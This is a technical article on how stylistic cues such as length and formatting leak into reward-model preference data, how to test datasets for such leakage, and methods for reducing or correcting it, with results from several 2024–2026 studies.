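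Differences in training data don't explain the result either. One Llama-based reward model and two Tülu-based ones were trained on the same preference dataset, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The policy model scored 56.4 with the Llama-based reward model and 59.5 and 60.3 with the Tülu-based ones.

This experiment varied the origin of the reward model, not the number of generators in its training data, so it is only indirect evidence about single-source pairs. It does show that accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't guarantee useful rewards during training. One possible reason is that a policy model's style changes during reinforcement learning and can move towards whatever style the reward model scores highly. In best-of-N sampling, all the candidates come from an unchanging model, so a general preference for that model's style doesn't affect which one is chosen.

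### Many generators, with one for each pair

A developer can use several generators and still have the same model write both responses in each pair. Frick and colleagues did this with four models in Preference Proxy Evaluations, and Malik and colleagues did it with five in the Precise Instruction Following subset.

This design keeps the main advantage of single-source pairs, which is that recognising the writer doesn't help predict the label, because every generator contributes chosen and rejected responses in the same proportion. It doesn't have to require more sampling, since each prompt still needs responses from only one model. Frick and colleagues gave each generator its own random sample of prompts and aimed for 128 usable prompts per generator from each test.

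Using several generators also spreads the handicap of judging one's own pairs across models. If a model scores 8.4 points lower on pairs it wrote, and it wrote a quarter of them, its overall score falls by about 2 points. Generators with different strengths can also make more prompts usable, since a prompt that one model answers correctly 99% of the time may be one that another answers correctly only half the time. And a problem with one generator, such as the length bias in Claude 3 Haiku's coding pairs, affects only part of the data, and a developer can spot it by comparing the generators.

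The design helps less with flaws that both responses in a pair share. Each pair still comes from a single model, so if one model always makes the teardrop claim and another never does, no pair contrasts a response that makes the claim with one that doesn't. Adding a third model that makes the claim half the time would help, because exactly one response would contain it in half of that model's pairs. A reward model could learn from those pairs to penalise the claim, including in other models' responses.

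The same limitation applies to a preference for a whole model's style. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to every response from model A and none to responses from model B. The bonus cancels within every single-source pair, so it doesn't change the loss. Yet a poor response from A with a base score of 1.0 would get 4.0 points and beat a good response from B with 2.5. Training on single-source pairs doesn't directly encourage such a bonus, but it doesn't remove an existing one either. The preferences that Malik and colleagues measured suggest that small bonuses are common.

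Comparing responses from A and B directly could correct the bonus, but mixing sources could bring back the confounds that single-source generation removes.

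## How can a dataset be tested for leakage?

A developer can test preference pairs for leakage before training on them, whichever design produced the pairs. The five checks below are ordered roughly from simplest to strongest. The first two need only the responses and their labels, and the others also need a reward model or judge.

| Check | Expected result if nothing leaks |
|---|---|
| Compare lengths | The chosen response is longer in about half of the pairs |
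| Train a style-only classifier | About 50% accuracy on new prompts |
| Score the responses with the prompt hidden | About 50% accuracy, if the responses alone can't show which is better |
| Compare pairs where style helps with pairs where it misleads | Similar accuracy on both |
| Paraphrase both responses and score them again | Similar accuracy before and after |

A dataset can pass any one of these checks and still leak, because each detects only certain kinds of cue.

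### Comparing lengths

The developer computes the average length of the chosen and rejected responses and counts how often the chosen one is longer. The count can expose a bias that looks small in the averages. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes sets of responses written to range from cold to warm. The response written to be warmest is only 7.7 words longer on average than the one written to be coldest, but it is longer in 79.5% of the sets.

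In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a benchmark for instruction following. It has 842 instructions and draws on 16 generators, but all eight responses to an instruction come from the same generator, as in RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following subset. Human annotators, or a script where one existed, marked whether each response obeyed each constraint. Two responses form a pair only if the chosen one obeys every constraint that the rejected one obeys, and at least one more. Two people then reviewed each pair, and both approved 71.2% of them, leaving 9,145 pairs.

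The chosen responses average 1,276 characters and the rejected ones 1,248, but the chosen response is longer in only 49.35% of pairs. Always picking the longer response would therefore do no better than chance, and Wen and colleagues conclude that length does not confound the labels.

These totals can't rule out leakage within particular kinds of constraint, because opposite biases can cancel, as they did for bullet points in mathematics and casual questions. In one of the paper's examples, the response must be a single sentence about holidays in Algiers. The chosen response has 21 words and the rejected one has 71. Constraints that favor long responses, such as a list of required keywords, could offset many pairs like this in the overall count. The developer should repeat the count for each kind of constraint.

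A length check also can't detect differences in writing quality, and the review of IF-RewardBench may have introduced one. Reviewers removed any pair whose responses differed greatly in style or quality, and any pair whose rejected response was better in these respects, so the small differences that remain should favor the chosen response. Any resulting leak is probably small, because a general preference for good writing evidently doesn't help reward models much on this benchmark. On the single-turn instructions, five reward models had rank correlations with the correct order of only 0.06 to 0.15, which means they ranked roughly 53% to 58% of pairs correctly.

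### Training a style-only classifier

To check for leakage, the developer trains a classifier like the one Curci and colleagues used to reach 83% and 100% AUROC on fixed-role pairs. Its features can include punctuation and common function words as well as length and layout. It should have no access to content, unlike the classifier in *More is Less*.

All pairs from one prompt must go into the same part of the split, either training or test. IF-RewardBench has about 11 pairs per instruction, built from about 7 responses, so splitting the pairs at random would often put the same response in both parts, and the classifier could score well by recognising it. The developer can also repeatedly swap the labels at random within pairs and retrain the classifier, to see what accuracy chance alone can produce.

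*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) applied such a classifier to benchmarks that pair a true answer with a false one. The classifier used six features of negation, hedging, length and vocabulary, and had no access to the question. On TruthfulQA it labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, mostly by counting negations. On HaluEval QA, where false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, its AUROC was 97.3%. Some of this leakage is hard to avoid, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions and the true answer often has to contain a "no" or "not".

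A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because, as Namjoo and colleagues point out, it rules out only the leakage that the chosen features can capture.

### Is 65% low enough?

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used style-only classifiers to defend a single-generator benchmark. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the response that suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in all 2,830 pairs. The prompt for the chosen response listed points the user wanted covered, and the prompt for the rejected one included instructions to avoid them. As in other pairs made by changing the prompt, these instructions could make the two responses differ in style.

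The first test measured word overlap between the two responses in a pair, which was about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chosen response shares 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words with the user's list as the rejected one, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that the difference lies in content. But responses with an overlap of 0.40 can still differ considerably in style. That overlap is even lower than the 0.50 that Sun and colleagues found between responses from different models, using a similar measure but other prompts.

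Ma and colleagues then trained two style-only classifiers for each of the benchmark's three subjects. One used the frequencies of 150 function words and scored between 61.4% and 65.0%. The other used five measures, including length and punctuation, and scored between 62.4% and 64.9%. They conclude that their method introduces "no exploitable stylistic shortcut".

The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. A single feature would give 65% accuracy if it appeared in 65% of chosen responses and 35% of rejected ones, which is a large gap. Each test split had only about 150 to 215 pairs, so the margin of error is 6 to 8 points, but 65% is clearly above chance. If the classifiers labelled one response at a time, and their scores for chosen and rejected responses follow bell curves of equal width, 65% accuracy on single responses would correspond to about 71% when choosing between the two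 responses in a pair.

Reward models don't do much better than style-only classifiers. On arts and entertainment, 14 of the 22 reward models and judges scored below the function-word classifier's 65.0%. The highest score on any subject was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. The better style-only classifier got 64.5% on those questions, so its advantage over guessing was more than half of Gemini's.

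That doesn't show that the reward models used style. The classifiers were trained on the benchmark's own pairs, so they learned which style differences marked the preferred response. Most of the reward models had no such training, and style would help them only if they already happened to score those styles higher. Style also can't solve the whole task. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 98% to 99% of pairs when it was given the user's list. A score near that level would be good evidence that a reward model had inferred the user's preferences, but a score of 65% or 70% is ambiguous.

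General quality also leaks. Human raters gave the chosen responses average helpfulness scores of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. Neither classifier measures helpfulness. Ma and colleagues attribute the reward models' above-chance scores to an overlap between what individual users want and what people generally value in an answer.

### Hiding the prompt

A dataset can be tested for leakage by hiding the prompts from a reward model and checking whether it can still pick the chosen responses. If it can, it must be using something in the responses themselves. This test covers every feature the reward model uses, including ones the developer didn't think to measure.

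Two studies suggest that reward models often depend little on the prompt when they compare responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and found that the gap between the two responses' scores stayed centred on its original value. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), using a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems raised a language model's average accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5%, and to 66.1% when the reward model couldn't see the problem.

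*Poolwise* (2026) can be consistent with these results, even though it found that whether a response belongs to its prompt affects the score 4 to 18 times as much as which response the reward model is scoring. A mismatched prompt can lower both responses' scores by a similar amount, which leaves the gap between them intact. A reward model can thus be very sensitive to the prompt and still rank two relevant responses mostly by their text.

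High accuracy without the prompt isn't always a sign of leakage. A mathematical solution often restates the problem, and a reader can spot an arithmetic error without seeing the question. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter model that reached 83% on TruthfulQA after training on the answers alone, but some of that accuracy may come from knowledge of which statements are true.

Instruction following allows a cleaner test because the developer can delete the constraint and keep the rest of the prompt. For "How does rain form? Answer without the letter u," the reward model would score the two responses with only "How does rain form?" as the prompt. Nothing in the shortened prompt favors either response, so accuracy should be near 50%. The developer should first remove any remarks in the responses that reveal the constraint, such as an opening promise to avoid a certain letter. The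 constraints should also vary, because a reward model trained only on letter-u prompts could learn to score text without a "u" higher whatever the prompt.

This check can miss a shortcut whose direction depends on the prompt. If short responses win under one constraint and long ones under another, deleting the constraint also removes the information about which length to prefer.

### Pairs of similar length, and pairs where style misleads

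The next check compares a reward model's accuracy on different parts of the dataset, including pairs whose responses are similar in length and pairs in which the usual style cue points to the rejected response.

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) used both to audit EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watched a video clip and chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven models wrote the descriptions in the dataset's second version, and the two descriptions in each pair came from different models. A classifier could tell from the words alone which model had written a description 99.5% of the time.

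The models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Always choosing the description from the model with the higher win rate matched the human choice in 66% of the 1,625 pairs without a tie. In the audit, the 552 pairs where it did not match are called counter-stereotypical. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which combine performance on the two possible verdicts. Random guessing scores near 50, as it does for accuracy.

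| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Similar length (310) | Counter-stereotypical (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Length and name of the generator | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Judge that reads the descriptions | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Judge that also receives video frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

On the full dataset, a predictor that saw only lengths and generator names did about as well as judges with 7 billion parameters. Matching for length hardly changed this, because the generators still differed in other ways. The counter-stereotypical pairs, in which the usual winner lost, were more informative. Both judges scored far below chance on them, picking the usual winner in 80% and 73% of cases. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the generator names, the score of a predictor that used only those names fell from 65.5 to 47.3, which confirms that it had relied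 on them.

Wrong labels can make results on counter-stereotypical pairs look worse than they should. One person labelled each pair, and a mistaken label is more likely to go against the usual winner than with it. If 15% of all labels were wrong at random, about 32% of the labels in the counter-stereotypical group would be wrong, and a perfect judge would score only 68% there. That is still far above the judges' scores of 20% and 27%, so mistakes on this scale can't explain their results. Better generators may also deserve to win more often, so some preference for them is justified.

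Sometimes a dataset is too confounded for this check. The first version of EmoPrefer used just two generators, and only one of its 563 pairs without a tie had descriptions of similar length.

A single-source dataset has no model whose responses are usually preferred over another's, so the developer can use the style-only classifier to identify misleading pairs instead. These are the pairs in which the classifier, trained on other prompts, picks the rejected response.

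### Paraphrasing both responses

In the last check, another model paraphrases both responses and the reward model scores them again. The reward model's accuracy should fall if it depended on particular phrases. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase the prompts and responses in RewardBench. The accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model fell by 5 points on chat and 12 on safety. Some of the loss could come from errors in the paraphrases, so the drop may overstate the effect of the original wording.

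A targeted change can be more informative than a general paraphrase. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen response always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the rejected one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy on the reasoning section, which includes these pairs, by only 5 points.

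Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B paraphrase every response in Personalized RewardBench. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so they are unlikely to have relied on exact wording. The result is weaker evidence about other cues, because a paraphrase can keep the length, level of detail and general quality of the original. For two of the models, the scores before paraphrasing also differ by more than 6 points from their averages in the paper's main results, so some other difference in the set-up affected their scores more than paraphrasing did. Retraining the style-only classifiers on the paraphrased responses would be a stronger test. If they still scored about 65%, the paraphrases would have left the style difference in place.

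For instruction-following data, the developer has to rerun the verifier after paraphrasing and keep only the pairs whose labels still hold, because a paraphrase can easily introduce a forbidden letter or exceed a word limit.

### An audit of 1,000 invented pairs

Suppose one model wrote both responses in each of 1,000 pairs, with one pair per prompt. Half of the prompts forbid a letter and half require five particular words. The developer has trained a reward model on other pairs made in the same way and runs all five checks.

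| Check | All pairs | Forbidden letter (500) | Required words (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is longer | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| Style-only classifier, one for all pairs | 52% | 51% | 53% |
| Style-only classifier, one for each kind of constraint | 70% | 68% | 72% |
| Reward model, full prompt | 71% | 70% | 72% |
| Reward model, constraint deleted | 52% | 51% | 53% |
| Reward model, pairs of similar length (250) | 66% | 66% | 66% |
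| Reward model, style favors chosen response (700) | 80% | 79% | 81% |
| Reward model, style favors rejected response (300) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reward model, both responses paraphrased | 70% | 69% | 71% |

When length is counted separately for each kind of constraint, shorter responses tend to win if the prompt forbids a letter, and longer ones tend to win if it requires words. A classifier trained separately on each kind can use this, along with other features, and reaches 70%. The overall length count, the single classifier and the test with the constraint deleted are all close to 50%, so a developer who looked only at those would miss the problem.

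That classifier's guesses divide the pairs into 700 where style favors the chosen response and 300 where it favors the rejected one. The reward model gets 560 of the first group right (80%) and 150 of the second (50%), for an overall accuracy of 71%. If style favored each response equally often, the model's expected accuracy would be the average of the two rates, or 65%. So about 6 of its 21 points above chance come from the imbalance in style, assuming the two groups are otherwise equally difficult. Its 66% accuracy on pairs of similar length fits this estimate, although with 250 pairs the margin of error is about 6 points.

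The paraphrase test adds little reassurance, because the reward model can still use length if the paraphrases are about as long as the originals.

The reward model has learned something about the constraints, because otherwise its accuracy would average 50% over the two groups. But it does no better than guessing when style favors the wrong response, and training on more pairs of the same kind would strengthen its reliance on style. The developer should correct the style imbalance within each kind of constraint, because length is already balanced overall.

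## How can the remaining leakage be reduced?

In the invented audit, the chosen response had the stylistic advantage in 700 of 1,000 pairs. A developer can respond by changing the pairs, changing what the reward model learns from them, or correcting the scores afterwards. Changing the pairs is often the easiest option for single-source data, because the generator can supply more responses. The other options can work without new responses, but they may also remove preferences the reward model should have.

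### Balancing style within the pairs

The developer could discard 400 of the 700 pairs in which style favors the chosen response, balancing each kind of constraint separately. This leaves 600 pairs. Weighting the pairs instead wastes less data. If each of the 700 pairs has a weight of about 0.71 in the loss and each of the other 300 has a weight of about 1.67, the two groups have equal total weight, and the dataset is roughly as informative as 840 equally weighted pairs.

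Strict matching can discard much more data. In Skywork's 2024 preference data, only 17,029 of 74,508 pairs have responses whose lengths differ by fewer than 30 words, according to *Patterning in Practice*. Keeping only those pairs would remove 77% of the dataset.

With single-source samples, the developer can often match lengths without losing any prompts. Three passing and five failing responses about rain make 15 possible pairs, and the developer can choose the pair closest in length instead of a random one. If failing responses are usually longer, they may still be longer in most of the closest pairs, so the developer should count how often this happens after matching. Matching length also leaves differences in features the developer hasn't measured, which may be why matching average lengths barely changed the results in *More is Less*. It can't be used when testing a 50-word limit, because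 length is the property being tested.

Another option is to have a model rewrite both responses in one style, such as plain prose. Rewriting only one would leave traces that distinguish it from the other. The generator is a good choice for the rewriting because it doesn't introduce another model's style. This adds two model calls per pair and another run of the verifier.

Crossing styles with labels reduces leakage further. If a developer trained on nine pairs per prompt, built like those in RM-Bench, each style would appear equally often among chosen and rejected responses. Knowing a response's style would then not help predict its label, even within one prompt. Smaller differences could remain, for example if the short version of the wrong answer is still slightly longer than the short version of the right one.

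A related method adds ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in style. Moya and colleagues proved that ties reduce reliance on spurious features in their log-linear setting. In the earlier example of a scorer that sees only polish, 800 pairs favored polish and 200 went against it, so the best bonus for polish was log 4, or 1.39 points. Adding 1,000 ties, each counted as half a win for each response, reduces the bonus to log(1,300/700), or 0.62.

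In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a looser version of this approach. They fine-tuned five existing reward models on ordinary preference data mixed with pairs built from rewrites, in which a model had raised or lowered features such as length and confidence. Average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong response has the more elaborate form, rose only from 52.5% to 54.5%. The training pairs didn't cover every combination of style and label, so covering them all might still produce a larger gain.

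### Giving the stronger model the worse response

In many mixed-source datasets, the stronger model usually writes the chosen response. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) reversed these roles to counteract the resulting preference for the stronger model's style.

Park and colleagues used two methods to make preference pairs. In the first, GPT-4 changed an instruction slightly and answered the changed version, so the rejected response was fluent but answered the wrong question. The chosen response answered the original instruction and came from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset. In the second, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a rejected response with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part, and the chosen response came from an existing dataset. They discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary data got right. This and other filters removed about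 60% of the pairs and left 8,504.

Those pairs made up only 3% of the data for a new judge based on Llama 3 8B, but its accuracy on 80 hand-made tests of bias rose from 66.3% to 85.0%. Filtering for difficulty may explain how so few pairs had such a large effect. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair's effect on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A pair that the model gets wrong with 95% confidence therefore has 19 times the effect of one it gets right with 95% confidence.

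Park and colleagues also tested the data on a reward model. Its accuracy on the harder chat pairs in RewardBench rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, while its accuracy on the ordinary chat pairs fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. Part of the gain probably arises because the training pairs resemble the test pairs, since many of RewardBench's harder pairs also have a rejected response that answers a slightly different prompt. On the hand-made tests, the number of correct judgments rose from 7 to 14 out of 17 on cases about length, but fell from 11 to 7 out of 12 on cases where the wrong response offers familiar knowledge instead of following the instruction.

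Park and colleagues warn that their data introduce a bias in the opposite direction and should only supplement other preference data. A reward model trained only on reversed pairs could learn to give lower scores to anything that sounds like GPT-4.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles to train a 72-billion-parameter reward model at NVIDIA. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the chosen responses, and its newer version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, wrote the rejected ones by answering slightly off-topic prompts. Two versions of one model probably differ less in style than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do, so these pairs are closer to single-source pairs.

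The team also told strong models to write subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work. In Park and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, leaving out the deliberately faulty responses lowered the judge's accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Reward models may have become better at spotting errors made on request, as Malik and colleagues' results also suggest. The NVIDIA reward model's 95.2% score on RewardBench doesn't show how much the reversed pairs contributed, because it reflects the model's size and all its training data.

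### Earlier changes to training

ODIN (2024) gives a reward model two outputs that share one network. Training pushes one output to correlate with length, the other to be uncorrelated with it, and their sum to predict the label. The developer then discards the length output and uses the other as the reward.

RRM (2025) adds training pairs in which the rejected response was written for another prompt, so a polished but irrelevant response loses to a relevant one. It also pairs two irrelevant responses and labels them a tie. A feature unrelated to the prompt, such as having many headings, predicts the label less well in the enlarged dataset. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their five reward models this way, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 56.8%.

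Length-normalised DPO, the variant behind Tülu 3, changes the loss for the policy model:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − (β/|y⁻|) log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Without the division, long responses have more influence on the loss. If training makes every token 2% more likely, the log ratio is 5.9 for a 300-token response and 0.6 for a 30-token one. Dividing by length gives 0.02 for both. This removes an advantage that the formula gave to length, but not one that comes from the labels. If chosen responses are usually longer, the policy model can still learn to write more.

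### Removing a direction from a trained reward model

Two methods from 2026 edit a reward model after training. A reward model represents the response as a list of several thousand numbers, h, just before scoring it. The last step is usually linear, so the score is w·h plus a constant, where w is a list of weights.

Fein and colleagues call their method, published in March, mechanistic reward shaping. To find the direction in h that corresponds to length, they took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a model pad them from an average of 171 words to 477. They averaged h over the padded solutions, subtracted the average over the short ones and scaled the result to length 1. With p for this direction, the edit replaces h with

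h − (p·h)p.

In a toy version, h has two numbers, one for content and one for length, with weights of 1 and 0.5. A short correct answer with h = (2, 1) scores 2.5, and a long wrong one with h = (1, 4) scores 3.0. Removing the length component changes the scores to 2.0 and 1.0, so the correct answer ranks first.

In an older reward model with a strong length bias, the edit reduced the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method needs no retraining, but a direction found on one kind of text may not work on another. For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new length direction instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

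BiasReducer, from September, edits w instead:

w − λ · ((w·c) / (c·c)) · c,

where c is the direction for a feature and λ is the strength of the edit. With the same direction and λ = 1, this gives exactly the same scores as the previous method. The difference lies in how BiasReducer chooses directions and strengths. It learns to detect seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and finds the direction in h that varies with each. It then picks the strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the features by how much they affect the scores and applies one or more of the edits. This step uses the new responses but not their labels.

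Liu and colleagues report these average accuracies for five reward models.

| Method | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten pairs | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| RRM-style fine-tuning | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

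Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that always favored the shorter response would score 100%. An edit that merely reverses the bias can therefore score well on both this test and the hard pairs in RM-Bench.

The edits also changed how policy models behaved. Reinforcement learning lengthened Qwen3 4B's responses from 274 words to 331 with the unedited reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality 4.29 out of 10 with the unedited reward model and 4.53 with the edited one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the edited reward model shortened responses without a meaningful change in quality.

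### Reweighting pairs by their effect on bias

Patterning, the method in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), changes how much each training pair counts. It first trains a reward model normally, then samples many slightly different versions of it. For each version, it records the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. If versions with a low loss on a training pair also tend to have a low loss on the hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve hard accuracy.

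The susceptibility of a measure φ, such as the loss on hard pairs, to training pair j is

χⱼ(φ) = −Cov(φ, lossⱼ − average loss),

where the covariance is taken over the sampled networks. The method then solves for a set of weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, and trains a new reward model with them. Some weights come out negative, in which case the researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses.

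Two targets were tried on Gemma 2 9B. The simple target used three losses, one each for easy, normal and hard pairs. The detailed target set these three losses separately for each of five subjects.

| Test | Before | Simple target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
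| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The simple target raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points but lowered easy accuracy by 14.0. On a dataset where style favors the right answer as often as the wrong one, expected accuracy would therefore barely change, from 65.0% to 65.1%. The reward model's mistakes depended less on style but were about as frequent. With the detailed target, the same calculation gives 67.3%, though accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. RM-Bench served as both target and test, and the researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets, so neither is a fully independent check.

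Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could trace side effects to the training pairs that caused them. With the simple target, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy pairs about harmless requests, where the right response is a helpful answer and the wrong one is a refusal. The method had given an average weight of 0.27 to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer beat a short refusal, compared with 0.97 across all pairs. Restoring those pairs to normal weight reversed about two thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on hard pairs. The weights also supported reversed roles, because the OffsetBias pairs in Skywork's data received more weight than average.

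The calculation took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, plus the time to train the new reward model. Developers can avoid repeating some of this work by reusing the weights. The weights raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Better training data can raise this accuracy far more than any of these methods. The best 2025 Skywork model, for example, reached 93.5%.

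### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry regression

Chatbot Arena corrects for style when it ranks models. It adds style features to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the probability of model i's response beating model j's becomes

σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Here θ is a model's strength, and each z is the difference between the two responses in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, scaled so that features are comparable. The regression estimates every θ and every feature's coefficient γ together from the votes. If γ for length is 0.25, a response that is one unit longer has 1.28 times the odds of winning, or a 56% chance against an otherwise equal response.

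A positive γ means that longer responses win more often than the models' strengths would predict, but it doesn't show why. Visitors may like length itself, or longer responses may contain more useful information, in which case the correction removes some real quality.

The regression also works only if the difference in style varies. If the data contain only two models, and one model's responses are always longer than the other's by the same amount, θᵢ − θⱼ and γz are both constant, so the regression can estimate their sum but not each term separately. The method is therefore a poor fit for many fixed-role datasets.

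When both responses come from the same model, θᵢ and θⱼ are equal and cancel, leaving σ(γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …), a style-only classifier. It can detect leakage in the labels, but there is no ranking of models to correct.

A developer can instead replace θᵢ − θⱼ with the difference in a reward model's scores, as the WorldPM team did on RM-Bench. This changes the meaning of γ again. Suppose the true log-odds of the label are q + c·d, where q is the difference in content, d is the difference in length and c is the leakage in the dataset. The reward model's score difference is q + b·d, where b is its own length bias. The γ·d term has to make up the difference between the two, (c − b)·d, so γ = c − b. A γ of −0.3 could mean that the reward model favors long responses by 0.3 on clean data, or that the reward model is unbiased and shorter responses win in the dataset. The developer can't distinguish these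 cases from the regression alone, and needs pairs in which length is balanced to find b.

### Correcting a judge or gating a reward

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting a judge to counter its own bias. One warns the judge about a particular bias before it decides. The other asks it to check its first verdict for that bias and then decide again.

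| Judge | Length: no help | Length: warning | Length: second look | Format: no help | Format: warning | Format: second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The warning did little to reduce either bias, while the second look helped all three judges but required extra model calls. In the formatting test, however, the wrong answer always had the professional layout and the right one was plain. A judge that penalized all formatted answers would score well on this test, so Yin and colleagues' results don't show that the second look would avoid penalizing correct, well-formatted answers.

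For instruction following, a verifier can stop style from outweighing a broken constraint. NVIDIA's reward model was trained on reversed pairs, but policy models trained against it still lost between 12 and 21 points on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to human-preferred qualities that conflict with strict constraints. When the verifier was the only reward, a badly written summary could get full marks for staying under 300 words.

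For the 14-billion-parameter model, they combined the two. A response that breaks a constraint gets 0, and one that satisfies it gets 1 + σ(s), where s is its reward-model score relative to other responses to the same prompt. Every response that satisfies the constraint therefore scores between 1 and 2, above any response that breaks it, however polished. The model's IFEval score was 56.2% before this stage and 81.9% at the end of all training. The method works only for constraints that a program can check while the policy model is training.

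### When the correction goes too far

Overcorrection replaces one style bias with its opposite. Fein and colleagues found this in several recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data to reduce length bias. These models were less likely to choose a correct solution over a wrong one if the correct solution was padded. Patterning with the simple target had a similar effect on harmless requests, where final accuracy was 52.2% on easy pairs and 89.1% on hard ones. Much lower accuracy on easy pairs than on hard ones suggests that a reward model now favors the plainer response.

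A reward model can also pass this check without its scores reflecting what the user asked for. If one user asks for an explanation of photosynthesis in under 50 words and another asks for a detailed guide with headings, a good reward model should score the short response higher for the first and the long one higher for the second. Over equal numbers of such prompts, its scores would show no overall correlation with length, even though length affected every score.

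The correction should remove the preference for length that stays the same whatever the prompt. Subtracting a fixed amount per word does this, but it also lowers the score of a long answer when the user asked for one. Removing a length direction may be safer if the network represents "has the requested length" separately from "is long", but harmful if the two overlap. Developers can check this by testing the edited model on some prompts that ask for short responses and others that ask for long ones.

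*RMGAP* (May 2026) is a broader test, with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that the response fits best. In one set about armed robbery, the prompt for a terse, formal response asks for a precise legal definition, while the prompt for a chatty one asks for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop.

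Each of the four responses is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the responses the same way every time, so it would pick the right one for only one of the four prompts. On pairwise comparisons, it would score exactly 50%, because whichever of two responses it preferred would be right for one of their prompts and wrong for the other.

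| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RMGAP, pairs | RMGAP, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | – | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 46.6% | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.1% | 70.0% | 49.2% |

The newer Llama model improved on both tests, so a reward model can resist irrelevant style and still respond to requests for style. But it gained 40 points on hard pairs and only 3 on RMGAP pairs, and the Qwen model beat it on RMGAP despite doing much worse on hard pairs. The two abilities therefore seem largely separate. The prompts and responses in RMGAP are synthetic, and real users may state their preferences less clearly. RMGAP tested 24 configurations, but none was a reward model edited to remove bias, so the effect of those edits on requests for style is still unknown.

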